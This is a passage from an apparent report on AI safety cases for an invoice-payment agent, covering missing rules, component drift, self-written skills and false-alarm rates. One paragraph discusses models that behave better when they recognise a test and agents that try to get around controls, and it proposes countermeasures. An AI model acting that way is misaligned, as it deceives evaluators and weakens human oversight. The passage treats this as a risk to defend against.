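A dated, signed document can also make people overconfident. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who say that safety cases create a false sense of assurance. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues recommend that the developer keep a safety case up to date for as long as the system is in use.

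### Cases the procedure handles badly

The wholesaler's rules are based on the assumption that a clerk would notice changed bank details. If the approval screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the clerk will approve the diverted payment, so fraud was already possible in May. An assessor could not work this out from the existing rules, but might see it by watching a clerk work for an hour.

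An assessor can at least estimate how many rules are missing with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams list rules independently. One finds 12, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's rules, so it probably found about half of all the rules, which puts the total near 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are missing. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to think of the obvious rules.

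Suppliers can change a component without telling the operator. If the component runs on the operator's own machines, the operator can keep the old version until someone has checked the new one. For a remote service, software can compare the list of tools and the inputs they accept with the baseline every day, and block any expansion. Neither measure detects a service whose behavior changes while its description stays the same. For that case, the operator relies on its own controls, such as a filter that lets only an invoice number and an amount leave the company.

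Agents that write their own tools can change too often for assessors to test each new tool separately. If an agent writes 20 skills a day, testing each one with 300 runs would take 6,000 runs a day. The operator could instead keep new skills in an isolated environment, test a week's worth together and then release them, which would make the agent somewhat less useful in the meantime. Alternatively, the assessor could rely on the upper bound set by the agent's environment, and reassess access only when the environment changes, such as when someone adds a login or opens a network route. The regular tests would still have to cover gains in competence.

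Some models may behave better when they recognise a test. If so, three hundred clean runs bound the failure rate only under test conditions, and more runs of the same kind won't show how the model behaves in real use. To make the test harder to recognise, the wholesaler could use copies of real invoices and a payment system that looks live but moves no money. It could also compare the assistant's behaviour in the test with its logs from real work. The closure doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests, because it assumes that the agent will do whatever it can. For severe outcomes, the operator should therefore prefer controls that hold even if the model tries to get around them.

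False alarms are a problem even when the rules are right. In the SkillReact study of skill pairs, an estimated 18 per cent of the flagged matches were real risks. At that rate, reviewers would see four or five false alarms for each real risk, and many would probably start approving changes without reading the warnings.

The wholesaler could reduce this by matching the response to the result. It would only log the March change, send the May result to whoever is responsible for payments, and block the July change until someone had dealt with it. It could also record whether each warning was correct and rewrite rules whose warnings are usually wrong. If a rule covers a severe harm but produces many false alarms, a control such as the phone call to the supplier is more reliable than another warning.
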